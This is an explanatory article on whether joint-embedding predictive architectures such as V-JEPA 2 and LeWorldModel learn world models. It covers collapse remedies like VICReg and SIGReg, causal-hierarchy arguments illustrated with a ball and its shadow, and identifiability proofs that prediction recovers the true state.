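# Whether joint-embedding predictive architectures learn world models

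## How a JEPA learns from video and actions

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a neural network that learns by predicting a compressed description of one observation from a compressed description of another. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper on how machines might learn as animals do, largely by watching. The training data is usually video. When the network also receives the action that a robot or simulated agent took between two frames, its developers call it a world model, because it can forecast where an action would lead. Critics dispute the name, arguing that a network that predicts accurately may have captured only regularities in the video and not their causes. Much of the dispute is about what the network predicts during training and which information it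 is given instead of having to infer.

### Predicting latents in place of pixels

A JEPA has two trained parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called the latent. The predictor uses the latent of the current frame to estimate the latent of the next one. The loss is the distance between that estimate and the latent the encoder computes from the real next frame. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the loss.

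LeCun wrote the general form as $D(s_y, \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z))$, where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the latents of two observations and $D$ is a distance. The extra input $z$ represents whatever the first observation doesn't determine about the second. In his example, a car approaches a fork in the road, and $z$ is 0 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right. None of the models described below use $z$, so each makes a single prediction for a given past and action, even when more than one future is possible.

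A pixel-predicting network would output the next frame itself, and its loss would compare the predicted and actual frames pixel by pixel. LeCun objects that the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond can't be predicted accurately over any long period, at least without "consuming enormous resources". In a video of a robot arm in front of a tree, the leaves may cover more pixels than the gripper, and a pixel loss weights them accordingly, however little they matter to the arm's task. If the encoder omits the leaves, a latent loss doesn't include them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument using blades of grass. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds that generating images is too slow for a planner that has to try out many possible actions. The argument is about dense signals such as video. Text is already compressed and discrete,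 so the problem does not arise there in the same way, as Litman points out in *The Annotated JEPA* (2026).

This argument overlooks the difference between unpredictable detail and irrelevant detail. The content of the latent depends on what this particular encoder and predictor can easily predict. LeCun partly acknowledges the problem in his paper, where he suggests adding hand-chosen training targets to steer the latent towards quantities that matter for a task.

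### Collapse and the remedies for it

Suppose the encoder outputs the same latent $c$ for every frame. The predictor can then output $c$ whatever the action, and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, even though the latent carries no information. This failure is called collapse. A JEPA can collapse this way because it computes its own prediction targets, unlike a pixel predictor, whose targets are real frames that training cannot change.

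The training loss itself leads towards the constant solution from any model that still makes errors. Shrinking all of a model's latents and predictions to a tenth of their size cuts the squared error a hundredfold without improving the forecasts. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a milder form of collapse, called dimensional collapse, in which the latents still vary but only within a few of the available dimensions.

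V-JEPA 2, Meta's large video model, guards against this by computing the targets with a second copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights, and a "stop-gradient" keeps training from adjusting them directly, so training cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The constant solution still has zero loss, but training usually does not end up there. Theory does little to explain why, since the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues note in *LeWorldModel* (2026).

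A simpler way to prevent collapse is to stop training the encoder. For DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues froze DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on well over 100 million pictures, and trained only a predictor on top. The predictor's targets cannot collapse because the frozen encoder keeps them fixed. However, the latent holds whatever DINOv2 extracts from photographs, whether or not the physics of the task depends on it. The experiments also give a little support to LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder to turn latents back into images for inspection, and performance got worse when they let the decoder's pixel error train the predictor too.

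The remedy that LeCun favoured in 2022 was *VICReg* (2021), which adds two penalties computed over a batch of examples. One applies whenever the standard deviation of a latent coordinate drops below 1, and the other grows with the covariance between different coordinates. Constant latents have a standard deviation of zero and incur the first penalty almost in full. PLDM, the latent dynamics model of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), carries this idea over to sequences with actions. As Maes and colleagues write it out, its loss has seven terms:

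- the prediction error;
- variance and covariance penalties across the batch;
- the same two penalties again across time;
- a term that keeps successive latents close together;
- a term that trains a small network to recover the action from two successive latents.

That makes six weights to tune. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings on one task, and the best one they report gives zero weight to the covariance across time and to recovering the action. The PLDM in their comparisons therefore has five terms.

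Variance and covariance penalties also allow some degenerate latents. Balestriero and LeCun construct a two-dimensional example in which all the points lie on two lines that form an X. Each coordinate taken alone is normally distributed, and the covariance between the two is zero, so the points satisfy both VICReg penalties.

### SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun instead prescribe the whole distribution of the latents. Their penalty, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian, which is a round cloud centred on zero with the same spread in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. Checking directly whether a batch of points in hundreds of dimensions follows this distribution is hard, so SIGReg reduces the problem to many easy checks, each on a list of single numbers.

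It draws a random direction, a vector $u$ of length 1, and computes $h_n = u \cdot z_n$ for every latent $z_n$ in the batch. These numbers are the projections of the latents onto a line. If the latents follow a standard Gaussian, their projections in every direction follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The converse also holds, because the Cramér–Wold theorem says that two distributions with the same projections in every direction are the same distribution. The X fails this test along either of its arms, where half of all the points project to zero.

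To measure how far a shadow is from the bell curve, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test:

$$T = \int w(t)\,\left|\hat\phi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt, \qquad \hat\phi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n}.$$

For each value of $t$, the formula wraps the numbers $h_n$ around a circle and averages their positions. Spread-out numbers partly cancel, and for a true bell curve the average is $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is about 0.14 at $t = 2$. Identical numbers do not cancel, so their average has length 1, and under complete collapse the gap at $t = 2$ is at least 0.86. The same penalty applies to shrinking the latents. SIGReg is the mean of $T$ over all the directions drawn, and $w$ is a weighting that gives less weight to large $t$. Balestriero and LeCun preferred this test to comparing moments such as skewness because its gradients stay bounded, and to tests that sort the data because sorting is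 awkward across many processors.

The case for a Gaussian assumes that nobody knows in advance which quantities people will want to read off the latents with a probe, a small model trained afterwards for that purpose. For linear probes, uneven spread provably adds error. For two common kinds of nonlinear probe, the round Gaussian provably minimises a standard measure of bias, and no other distribution does. These results don't imply that the true state of the world, the positions and velocities behind the images, has a Gaussian distribution, and often it will not.

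The guarantee against collapse is also weaker in practice than in the limit. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) gives a formula for how much unequal variance across a Gaussian's dimensions changes the variance of its projection onto a random direction. LeWorldModel uses latents of 192 numbers in batches of 128. If those latents collapsed into half of their dimensions while keeping their total variance, the variance of a projection would typically differ from 1 by about 0.10, according to the formula. But with 128 points from a Gaussian that has equal variance in every direction, sampling alone produces a deviation of about 0.125. In a single projection, the effect of losing 96 dimensions is therefore smaller than the noise. Using many directions and batches recovers some of the signal, and Balestriero and LeCun rely on this. In their experiments, 16 new directions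 at every step worked better than a fixed set of thousands. Their claim to rule out collapse "by construction" looks solid for complete collapse but less so for partial collapse.

### LeWorldModel step by step

LeWorldModel combines SIGReg with a predictor that takes actions as input. It has about 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues trained it on one graphics processor in a few hours. One of their test tasks is Push-T, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent, drawn as a blue dot, pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position. For this task, they trained the model on 20,000 recorded episodes containing images and actions but no rewards.

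Each frame is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The encoder, a small vision transformer, cuts the frame into patches, processes them together and summarises the whole image in one vector. A further layer maps this vector to the final latent of 192 numbers, a reduction by a factor of 784. This layer is there because the transformer ends with a normalisation step that would otherwise interfere with the SIGReg penalty.

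The model uses every fifth frame, so it groups the five actions between two frames together. The predictor, a second transformer, receives this group along with the latents of recent frames (three on Push-T). The earlier frames matter because a single frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving. The actions rescale and shift the predictor's internal signals at every layer. These adjustments start at zero, so the actions have no influence on the forecast at first and gain it gradually during training.

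The predictor outputs $\hat z_{t+1}$, its guess at the next latent, and the encoder computes the real one, $z_{t+1}$, from the next frame. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ is the batch of latents, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and SIGReg averages over 1,024 random directions. The number of directions made hardly any difference to the results, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only weight to tune. After training, a planner can search for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to the latent of a goal image.

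There is no stop-gradient and no second encoder, so the prediction error also adjusts the encoder that computes the target. Training can therefore reduce the error either by improving the predictor or by changing the encoder until the next latent is easier to predict. Changing the encoder can remove the leaves from the latent, as LeCun intended, but it could equally remove a small, erratically moving object that matters. SIGReg does not prevent this, because it fixes the shape of the cloud without constraining which image features the latent encodes. No term in the loss refers to the block's position or angle, so the latent contains them only if they helped with prediction.

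The Gaussian target may also cause trouble in very simple worlds. In Two-Room, another of the test tasks, a dot moves between two rooms, and two numbers fully describe its position. SIGReg still pushes the latents to spread over all 192 dimensions. *UR-JEPA* (2026) notes that SIGReg spreads latents over every available dimension, whatever the true dimension of the data. Maes and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason their model plans worse than its rivals in Two-Room.

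### Three kinds of model under one name

People use "JEPA" for models that differ in what they learn about actions. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, whose encoder has up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video without action data. They hid patches of each clip and trained a predictor to fill in the latents of the hidden patches. They write that the model's predictions "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions".

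V-JEPA 2-AC adapts V-JEPA 2 for robots. It keeps the encoder frozen and adds a new predictor with 300 million parameters, trained on under 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Its latent for each frame is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 numbers in total, compared with 192 for LeWorldModel. The loss is the sum of the one-step prediction error and the error of a two-step rollout, in which the predictor uses its first predicted latent as input for predicting the second.

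Two features of this set-up matter for any causal interpretation of it. The predictor receives the pose of the robot's hand at every step, as seven numbers for position, orientation and grip, so it does not have to work out the pose from the image. The "action" is the difference between one recorded pose and the next, so it describes the movement the hand made, which may not be the movement the operator commanded. If the hand jammed against the table, the recorded action would be close to zero. The model therefore learns to predict what the scene will look like after the hand has moved by a given amount, which is easier than predicting what will happen if the robot tries to move it.

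PLDM and LeWorldModel belong to the third kind, which trains the encoder and predictor together on frames and actions. Errors in predicting the result of an action change the encoder as well as the predictor, so the actions help determine what the latent contains. In V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, the encoder was fixed before training on actions began. A result about one kind is therefore weak evidence about the others.

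| Model | Training of the encoder | Role of actions | Guard against collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video and images | None | Moving-average target encoder |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | None beyond V-JEPA 2 (frozen) | Input to a new predictor | Frozen encoder |
| DINO-WM | None beyond DINOv2 (frozen) | Input to a new predictor | Frozen encoder |
| PLDM | Recorded frames and actions | Input to the predictor; also shape the encoder | VICReg-style penalties |
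| LeWorldModel | Recorded frames and actions | Input to the predictor; also shape the encoder | SIGReg |

### The line in late 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He still dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem in a 2026 talk at the computer-vision conference ECCV, according to Leiphone's Chinese report *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) keeps the Gaussian constraint and trains one network both to predict the next latent and to generate actions. On tasks that involve contact between objects, it had a success rate of 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs.

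SIGReg has also spread beyond video to gene-expression data, where *LeCellModel* (2026) uses it as the only protection against collapse and reports less stable training with VICReg in its place. Researchers now disagree about the target distribution. *UR-JEPA* replaces the Gaussian with a target whose dimension the user sets, which should suit worlds like Two-Room better. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) keeps the random projections and the Epps–Pulley test but trains the latents to spread evenly through a solid ball.

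## What separates a world model from a compression

The term "world model" has no agreed definition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls it a "buzzword" in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and quotes three definitions. The loosest covers any internal representation that simulates aspects of the external world. A stricter one covers only representations that "preserve the causal structure of the environment" as far as an agent's tasks require. The third adds that these representations must be efficient to compute with. Whether a JEPA counts as a world model depends a good deal on which definition one uses.

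### Rival definitions

LeCun (2026) defines a world model as "a causal model" in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University. The model receives an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation space. He excludes simulators, digital twins and video generators.

LeCun was more guarded at a workshop panel the same year. Asked how a JEPA learns causal connections, he said that it doesn't in any principled sense, according to an attendee's notes, *Panel Discussion*. Its training data has a causal form, because each example is a state, an action and the next state, but the system performs no causal inference. Yoshua Bengio objected that people can also reason about interventions nobody could carry out, such as moving the sun. LeCun replied that a good predictor can work out what would have happened under different actions,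 within limits.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, define a world model without reference to actions, as a representation that linearly recovers the true state. This means that $f(g(z)) = Qz$ for some matrix $Q$, where $z$ is the true state, $g(z)$ is the image of it and $f$ is the encoder. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, use a more general version, $\Phi(x) = T(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the encoder, $x$ is the observation and $T$ comes from a class of simple maps. Without the restriction to simple maps, every encoder that lost no information would qualify, however badly it scrambled the state. A companion blog post, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, explains that they define the term by what the representation contains because two video models can reach the same minimal training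 loss when one has extracted physical regularities and the other has memorised patterns.

*From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection regulator CNIL, describes a split between "understanding the world" and "predicting the future", and places LeCun on the second side. His work with Klindt also puts him on the first. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only the state, and that a network must still learn how actions change it. A network could therefore satisfy their definition while mispredicting the effect of every action. It could also predict these effects well from a latent that scrambles the state.

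In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) judge world models against a traditional simulator, using eight capabilities that include a physics engine and a readable state. Only 6 of the 163 systems they audited let a user query the states of objects or physical parameters at run time. LeCun would presumably reject this standard, since he lists simulators among the things world models should not be. But the paper's criticism of generative models doesn't depend on that standard. They say these models learn which visual patterns occur together in the training data rather than the physical laws behind them, and a network that predicts latents could have the same fault.

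### A ball and its shadow

Suppose a ball rolls along a glass shelf one metre above the floor, under a lamp two metres above the floor. A camera films the ball and its shadow. Call the horizontal positions of the ball, the lamp and the shadow $B$, $L$ and $S$, in centimetres. Light travels in straight lines, so $S = 2B - L$. In all the recordings the lamp hangs at $L = 0$, so the shadow's position is twice the ball's.

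*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about such a scene into three levels. At the level of association, we ask what seeing one thing implies about another, written $P(y \mid x)$. A shadow at 40 implies a ball at 20 and vice versa, so the association does not determine which produces the other.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, and Pearl writes its effect as $P(y \mid do(x))$. If someone puts the ball at 30, the shadow appears at 60, but if they shine a torch on the floor until the shadow vanishes, the ball stays where it was. If the ball is at 20 and someone moves the lamp from 0 to 10, the shadow shifts from 40 to 30 and the ball doesn't move.

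A counterfactual question concerns an event that has already happened. If a push that would normally move the ball 10 centimetres moves it 12 because of a draught, then without the push the ball would have rolled 2 centimetres and its shadow would have moved 4. Working this out requires keeping the draught from that occasion and changing only the push. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions by time, with the former typically about the future and the latter about the past. The literature on world models often blurs this distinction. For example, *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) calls a planner's question counterfactual, but the question is interventional when the planner is comparing actions that nobody has taken yet.

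A structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question. It gives each variable $V_j$ an equation $V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j)$, where $PA_j$ stands for its direct causes, or parents, and $U_j$ for outside influences that the model doesn't explain. In the example,

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + A_t + U_t, \qquad S_t = 2B_t - L_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the distance the push adds, $U_t$ is the effect of the draught, and $L_t$ is wherever someone has hung the lamp. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation, writes in the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. The equations therefore have a direction. Rearranging the second one to $B_t = (S_t + L_t)/2$ is correct arithmetic and a good way to infer the ball's position from its shadow. Read as a mechanism, it would mean that changing the shadow moves the ball.

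Information from one level is not in general enough to answer questions at a higher one, a result that *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits to Bareinboim and colleagues (2022). Assumptions can sometimes supply what is missing. For example, Pearl gives a formula that computes the effect of an intervention from passive data, but it is valid only if the investigator already knows which variables affect which.

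A JEPA with a single-number latent, trained on the recordings, could learn an encoder that tracks the ball or one that tracks the dark patch on the floor. SIGReg fixes the scale of the latents, which removes the factor of two, so the two encoders can output exactly the same number for every recorded frame. Their prediction errors are then identical, and a probe for the ball's position works perfectly on both. They differ only in what they would output for frames unlike any in the recordings. For example, if the lamp moves while the ball is at rest, only the patch encoder's output changes.

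A larger latent has room for both objects but may not help. If one coordinate encoded the ball and another the shadow, the two coordinates would be perfectly correlated in the recordings, and SIGReg penalises such correlation.

Adding actions to the data settles whether the latent tracks the ball or its shadow only if some of those actions break the fixed relation between their positions. Pushing the ball moves the shadow, but sweeping a hand through the shadow on the floor doesn't move the ball, contrary to what a model that mistook the shadow for the object would predict. Recordings of ordinary pushes under a fixed lamp don't separate the two encoders, because the shadow is still at twice the ball's distance after every push.

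### The sceptical argument

Sceptics about JEPAs argue that a low prediction error doesn't show which internal structure the network learned, because training rewards only prediction on the recorded data, and several different structures predict that data equally well. Resani and Shi make this argument. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) also make it in *I Act Therefore I Am*, and add that a network relying on correlations may fail when the environment changes.

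The first premise describes the loss correctly. LeWorldModel's loss has a prediction term and a term against collapse, and neither involves causes. Pearl holds that the choice of objective makes no difference so long as the system only optimises some property of the observed data. But observed data can include the results of interventions. Pearl also says that randomised trials reveal the effects of actions, and that children learn such effects through play. If a random number generator had chosen every push, the recordings would be a randomised trial of pushing, and a network's accurate predictions of them would be answers to interventional questions about pushes.

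Recorded actions often come instead from people or trained policies responding to their surroundings. Suppose the operator pushes the ball only when a fan outside the camera's view is running. The push moves the ball 10 centimetres and the fan moves it another 5. The ball moves 15 centimetres after every recorded push, so the network learns to predict 15. That prediction will be wrong when a planner pushes with the fan off. Resani and Shi describe this kind of case, in which the policy and the scene share a hidden cause. The first premise therefore applies fully to passive video, and to action data to the extent that something unrecorded influenced the actions.

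The second premise can be proved for observations taken one at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that any set of continuous variables can be turned into independent standard Gaussians by some invertible map. Rotating these Gaussians by any angle and then inverting the map produces new variables that have exactly the same distribution as the true ones and account for the images equally well. Without further assumptions, no number of images is enough to tell the true variables from the new ones.

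Zhang and colleagues reply that training doesn't choose among equally good solutions at random. Neural networks tend towards simple functions, which might favour the solution that recovers the true variables. To measure simplicity, they treat all variables as strings of bits with values 1 and −1 and write each function as a sum of products of bits. The degree of the function is the number of bits in its longest product. For example, the larger of two bits is $\tfrac12(1 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$, which has degree 2. For a single task, they prove that computing the answer directly is never more complex than first recovering the state. With many tasks, a shared representation can reduce the total complexity. If the tasks also tend to be simple functions of the true variables, the representation with the lowest total complexity consists of those variables, up to their order and sign.

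This weakens the premise but does not remove it. The tasks in the proof are fixed functions of the input, whereas a JEPA's targets change as its encoder trains. The simplest feature that works also need not be the cause. A large dark patch on a pale floor could easily be simpler to detect than the ball. Mitchell describes a network that relied on a simple but wrong feature to classify photographs of skin lesions. It treated rulers as a sign of malignancy because photographs of malignant lesions in its training set were more likely to include one.

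Varied data breaks the tie more dependably. If people bump the lamp at random in some of the recordings, the shadow becomes harder to predict than the ball. The JEPA loss then favours the right answer, because a single-number latent gets a lower prediction error by tracking the ball. The second premise therefore depends on the recordings, and sceptics have to establish it for each set.

Resani and Shi tested models in a synthetic world with four objects in a ring, each of which influences the next, and three nuisance variables that play no part in the mechanism. Each action strikes one object but does not specify which. During training, a hidden context gave the nuisance variables a 0.95 correlation with the action, and the test reversed that correlation. The models kept each variable in its own slot, a reserved part of the latent. Models that had to send the action to a single slot sent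 it to a nuisance slot in every test case. Extra training on which slot responded first raised the accuracy to 99.95%.

Of the five models compared, however, the one with the lowest prediction error spread the action over all the slots, so it did not represent where the action entered. Its error was about a fifth lower than that of the model that located the right object. The worst failure did show up in the error, since the models that chose nuisance slots had more than three times the error of the lowest-error model. But among the other three models, the one that located the right object had the highest error.

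The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is limited. It leaves open whether the network learned the ball or the shadow, and gives no reason to think it was the shadow. It also concerns only errors that are low, not zero. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that for worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules, a model that exactly predicts the permitted next steps after every valid sequence has recovered the rules, but near-perfect prediction does not imply this. Its example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

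Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all of the turns the networks predicted were legal. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets, and route planning failed when they introduced detours. These networks were sequence models that predict symbols, so the result is not direct evidence about what JEPAs learn, but it shows that a next-step score can be close to perfect even when the underlying map is badly wrong.

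### Which distinctions survive

One reply to the sceptics is that the contrast between a world model and a compression is false, because every model compresses. LeCun's slides list levels of description from quantum fields through molecules and organisms to societies. He argues that the higher levels contain less detail, which makes longer-range prediction possible. On this view, omitting most of the image from its latent is not a flaw in a JEPA.

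Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, judges a latent by whether it keeps the distinctions its use requires, not by how much information it keeps. Kim also warns that a latent can be sufficient for predicting observations but lack a distinction that matters for choosing actions. Mitchell makes a related point with a series of models of the solar system, borrowed from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulation of gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier. All three are compressions, but they can be used to answer different questions.

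Automata theory has a precise way to say which distinctions matter. In the definition that *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) gives, two strings of symbols are equivalent if every continuation is valid after both or after neither. The same idea works for a world with actions. Call two histories $h$ and $h'$ equivalent if, for every sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ of any length,

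$$P(o_1, \dots, o_k \mid h, do(a_1, \dots, a_k)) = P(o_1, \dots, o_k \mid h', do(a_1, \dots, a_k)),$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are the observations that follow. Two situations are then the same state if nothing anyone could do would ever reveal a difference between them. A good latent should lead to the same forecasts for equivalent histories and to different forecasts for the rest.

A ball at 20 with the lamp at 0 casts a shadow at 40, and so does a ball at 25 with the lamp at 10. An encoder that tracks only the shadow therefore gives both cases the same latent. If the lamp is then set to 0 in both, the shadow stays at 40 in the first case and moves to 50 in the second, so anyone who can move the lamp can show that the encoder has merged two different states. If the lamp could never move from 0, the second case would never arise, and tracking the shadow would preserve every distinction that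 tracking the ball does. Sceptics and defenders would then have nothing observable to disagree about. Much of their dispute is about the range of actions and circumstances that a world model ought to cover.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests from this kind of equivalence. The first checks whether a model treats different routes to the same state alike. For the ball, two pushes of 10 should lead to the same forecasts as one push of 20, once the ball has come to rest. The second checks whether the model distinguishes different states. This second test can be hard to run with random actions. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, a sequence of four moves reveals the difference, but roughly $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not.

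The test also requires deciding what counts as an observation. If every pixel counts, a JEPA that drops the leaves on a tree fails, even though LeCun intended it to drop them. If only the model's own latents count, a collapsed network passes, because it represents every future identically. The test therefore needs variables from outside the model, such as the positions of objects, and which variables to use depends on what the model is for. This is a good reason for the stricter definition that Mitchell quotes to include a clause about an agent's tasks.

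Equivalence does not determine how a latent arranges the information it keeps. A latent with the coordinates $B + L$ and $B - L$ preserves every distinction between positions of the ball and the lamp, but neither coordinate corresponds to a single object, so moving the lamp alone changes both. *DSReg* (2026) distinguishes linear identifiability, which allows such mixtures, from component-wise identifiability, which rules them out. Klindt and colleagues warn against representations that mix an object's position with its colour, but they prove only linear identifiability up to a rotation, and a rotation can mix those two. The mixing hardly matters for reading out the state, since a linear probe can undo it. It matters more when one part of the world changes. If someone swaps in a heavier ball, only the equation for $B$ needs correcting in the unmixed latent, whereas both coordinates of the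 mixed latent now respond differently to a push.

### Four claims

The dispute over whether JEPAs learn world models comes down to four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest. The order is rough, because a model with mixed coordinates can still predict the effects of actions correctly.

1. The state is present. A probe can read the positions of the ball and the lamp from the latent.
2. The state is separable. One coordinate follows the ball and another follows the lamp, so either can change without the other.
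3. Action effects are right. The model predicts where the ball and the shadow will end up after a push or a movement of the lamp, including actions that the operator in the recordings would not have chosen.
4. Mechanisms survive change. After a change to one part of the world, such as the weight of the ball, the model's predictions about the other parts still hold, and only the changed part needs relearning.

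## Proofs that prediction recovers the state of the world

Tests on a trained network show only what that network learned, while a proof can cover every network that reaches the lowest possible loss, whatever its architecture or starting weights. Statisticians use the term identifiability for a guarantee that all such networks recover the true state. The guarantee usually leaves some ambiguity about the state, and it is stronger when it leaves less.

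The encoder computes a latent $h(z)$ from an image of the true state $z$. Linear identifiability means that $h(z) = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The latent may still mix variables, as the coordinates $B + L$ and $B - L$ mix the ball and the lamp. Component-wise identifiability means that each coordinate is a single true variable, though the variables may be reordered and rescaled.

A proof that prediction recovers the state of the world needs assumptions beyond accurate prediction, because different latents can predict equally well. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder and predictor make no errors, one can multiply every latent by an invertible matrix, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. Nonlinear distortions can also leave the error at zero. For example, if the encoder's output is changed by cubing each coordinate, the new predictor can take cube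 roots, apply the original predictor, and cube the result.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Klindt and colleagues published the main result in May 2026 and revised the paper in November. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The state consists of $N$ independent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution.
- Between frames, every variable follows $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The number $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all variables.
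- The image determines the state. The function that turns states into images can be as nonlinear as one likes, provided that no two states look the same.
- The latent has exactly $N$ coordinates, and together they follow a standard Gaussian distribution.
- The encoder can represent any function, and training finds the best one with unlimited data.

Each variable drifts back towards zero while noise pushes it around, and $\rho$ is the correlation between its values in successive frames. The loss is

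$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between successive latents. There is no predictor here, or only a trivial one that forecasts no change. The theorem states that $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and that an encoder reaches this minimum exactly when $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is linear identifiability with only a rotation left undetermined.

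For worlds of this kind, the theorem is a reply to the sceptics' argument that many structures fit the data equally well. That argument is valid for single images. For example, if each point in a two-dimensional standard Gaussian cloud is rotated around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, the resulting spiral scrambles the state but the cloud is still a standard Gaussian, so SIGReg cannot detect the change. Pairs of successive frames reveal it, because the spiral pulls neighbouring states apart and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues scrambled a simulated state with this spiral, and the trained encoder recovered the original state up to a rotation.

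### Why distorted features lose

If a latent coordinate has variance 1, its contribution to the loss is 2 minus twice its correlation with itself one frame later. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the features that correlate best across frames. A true variable $z$ has a correlation of $\rho$. To see what happens to its square, subtract the mean and compute the expected next value:

$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2 (z^2 - 1).$$

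The square has a correlation of only $\rho^2$ across frames, because the noise blurs it more than the variable itself. The functions $z$, $z^2 - 1$ and $z^3 - 3z$ are the Hermite polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, and the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$ has correlation $\rho^k$. Products of different variables follow the same rule, so $z_1 z_2$, which has degree 2, has correlation $\rho^2$.

Any feature with finite variance is a sum of these polynomials and their products. Terms of different degree do not correlate with one another, even across frames, so the correlation of the whole feature is a weighted average,

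$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the feature's variance at degree $k$. For $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.90 and a quadratic one 0.81. A feature with half its variance in each has 0.855. Their contributions to the loss are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.29. Every bit of nonlinearity costs something, so at the minimum each latent coordinate is a linear combination of true variables. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, which makes the matrix a rotation. Klindt and colleagues checked the reasoning in the proof-checking language Lean, entering textbook facts such as the Hermite rule as axioms.

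The proof depends on the trivial predictor. A more flexible predictor could undo a distortion before forecasting and reapply it afterwards, as in the cube example, and LeWorldModel's predictor is a large transformer. In a test with eight variables, adding a predictor made little difference. A linear readout explained 98.9% of the state's variance without a predictor, 98.7% with a linear one and 98.8% with a small neural network. For the neural network, this has been shown only by experiment.

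Klindt and colleagues used up to 4,096 variables in their main experiments, up from 1,024 in the first version of the paper. They passed a random Gaussian state through an invertible network and trained an encoder on the output. With SIGReg, the share of variance explained, $R^2$, stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 it fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch from 256 examples to 1,024 raised it to 0.9994. The test was easier in one respect, because the encoder's architecture mirrored the network it had to invert. The results therefore show that training can find the optimum when the encoder has the right form, but not that an ordinary vision network can recover the state from camera images.

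VICReg recovered a Gaussian state as well as SIGReg did, up to 2,048 variables. Such recovery is therefore no reason to prefer SIGReg, as *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) also observes. The balance between the two parts of the loss mattered more than the choice between them. In a two-variable test, giving SIGReg half the total weight produced latents that were Gaussian but contained almost no information about the state.

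### How close is close enough

No real network reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of one that comes near it. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value possible for latents with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far their covariance matrix is from the identity. Then some rotation $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z) - Qz\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

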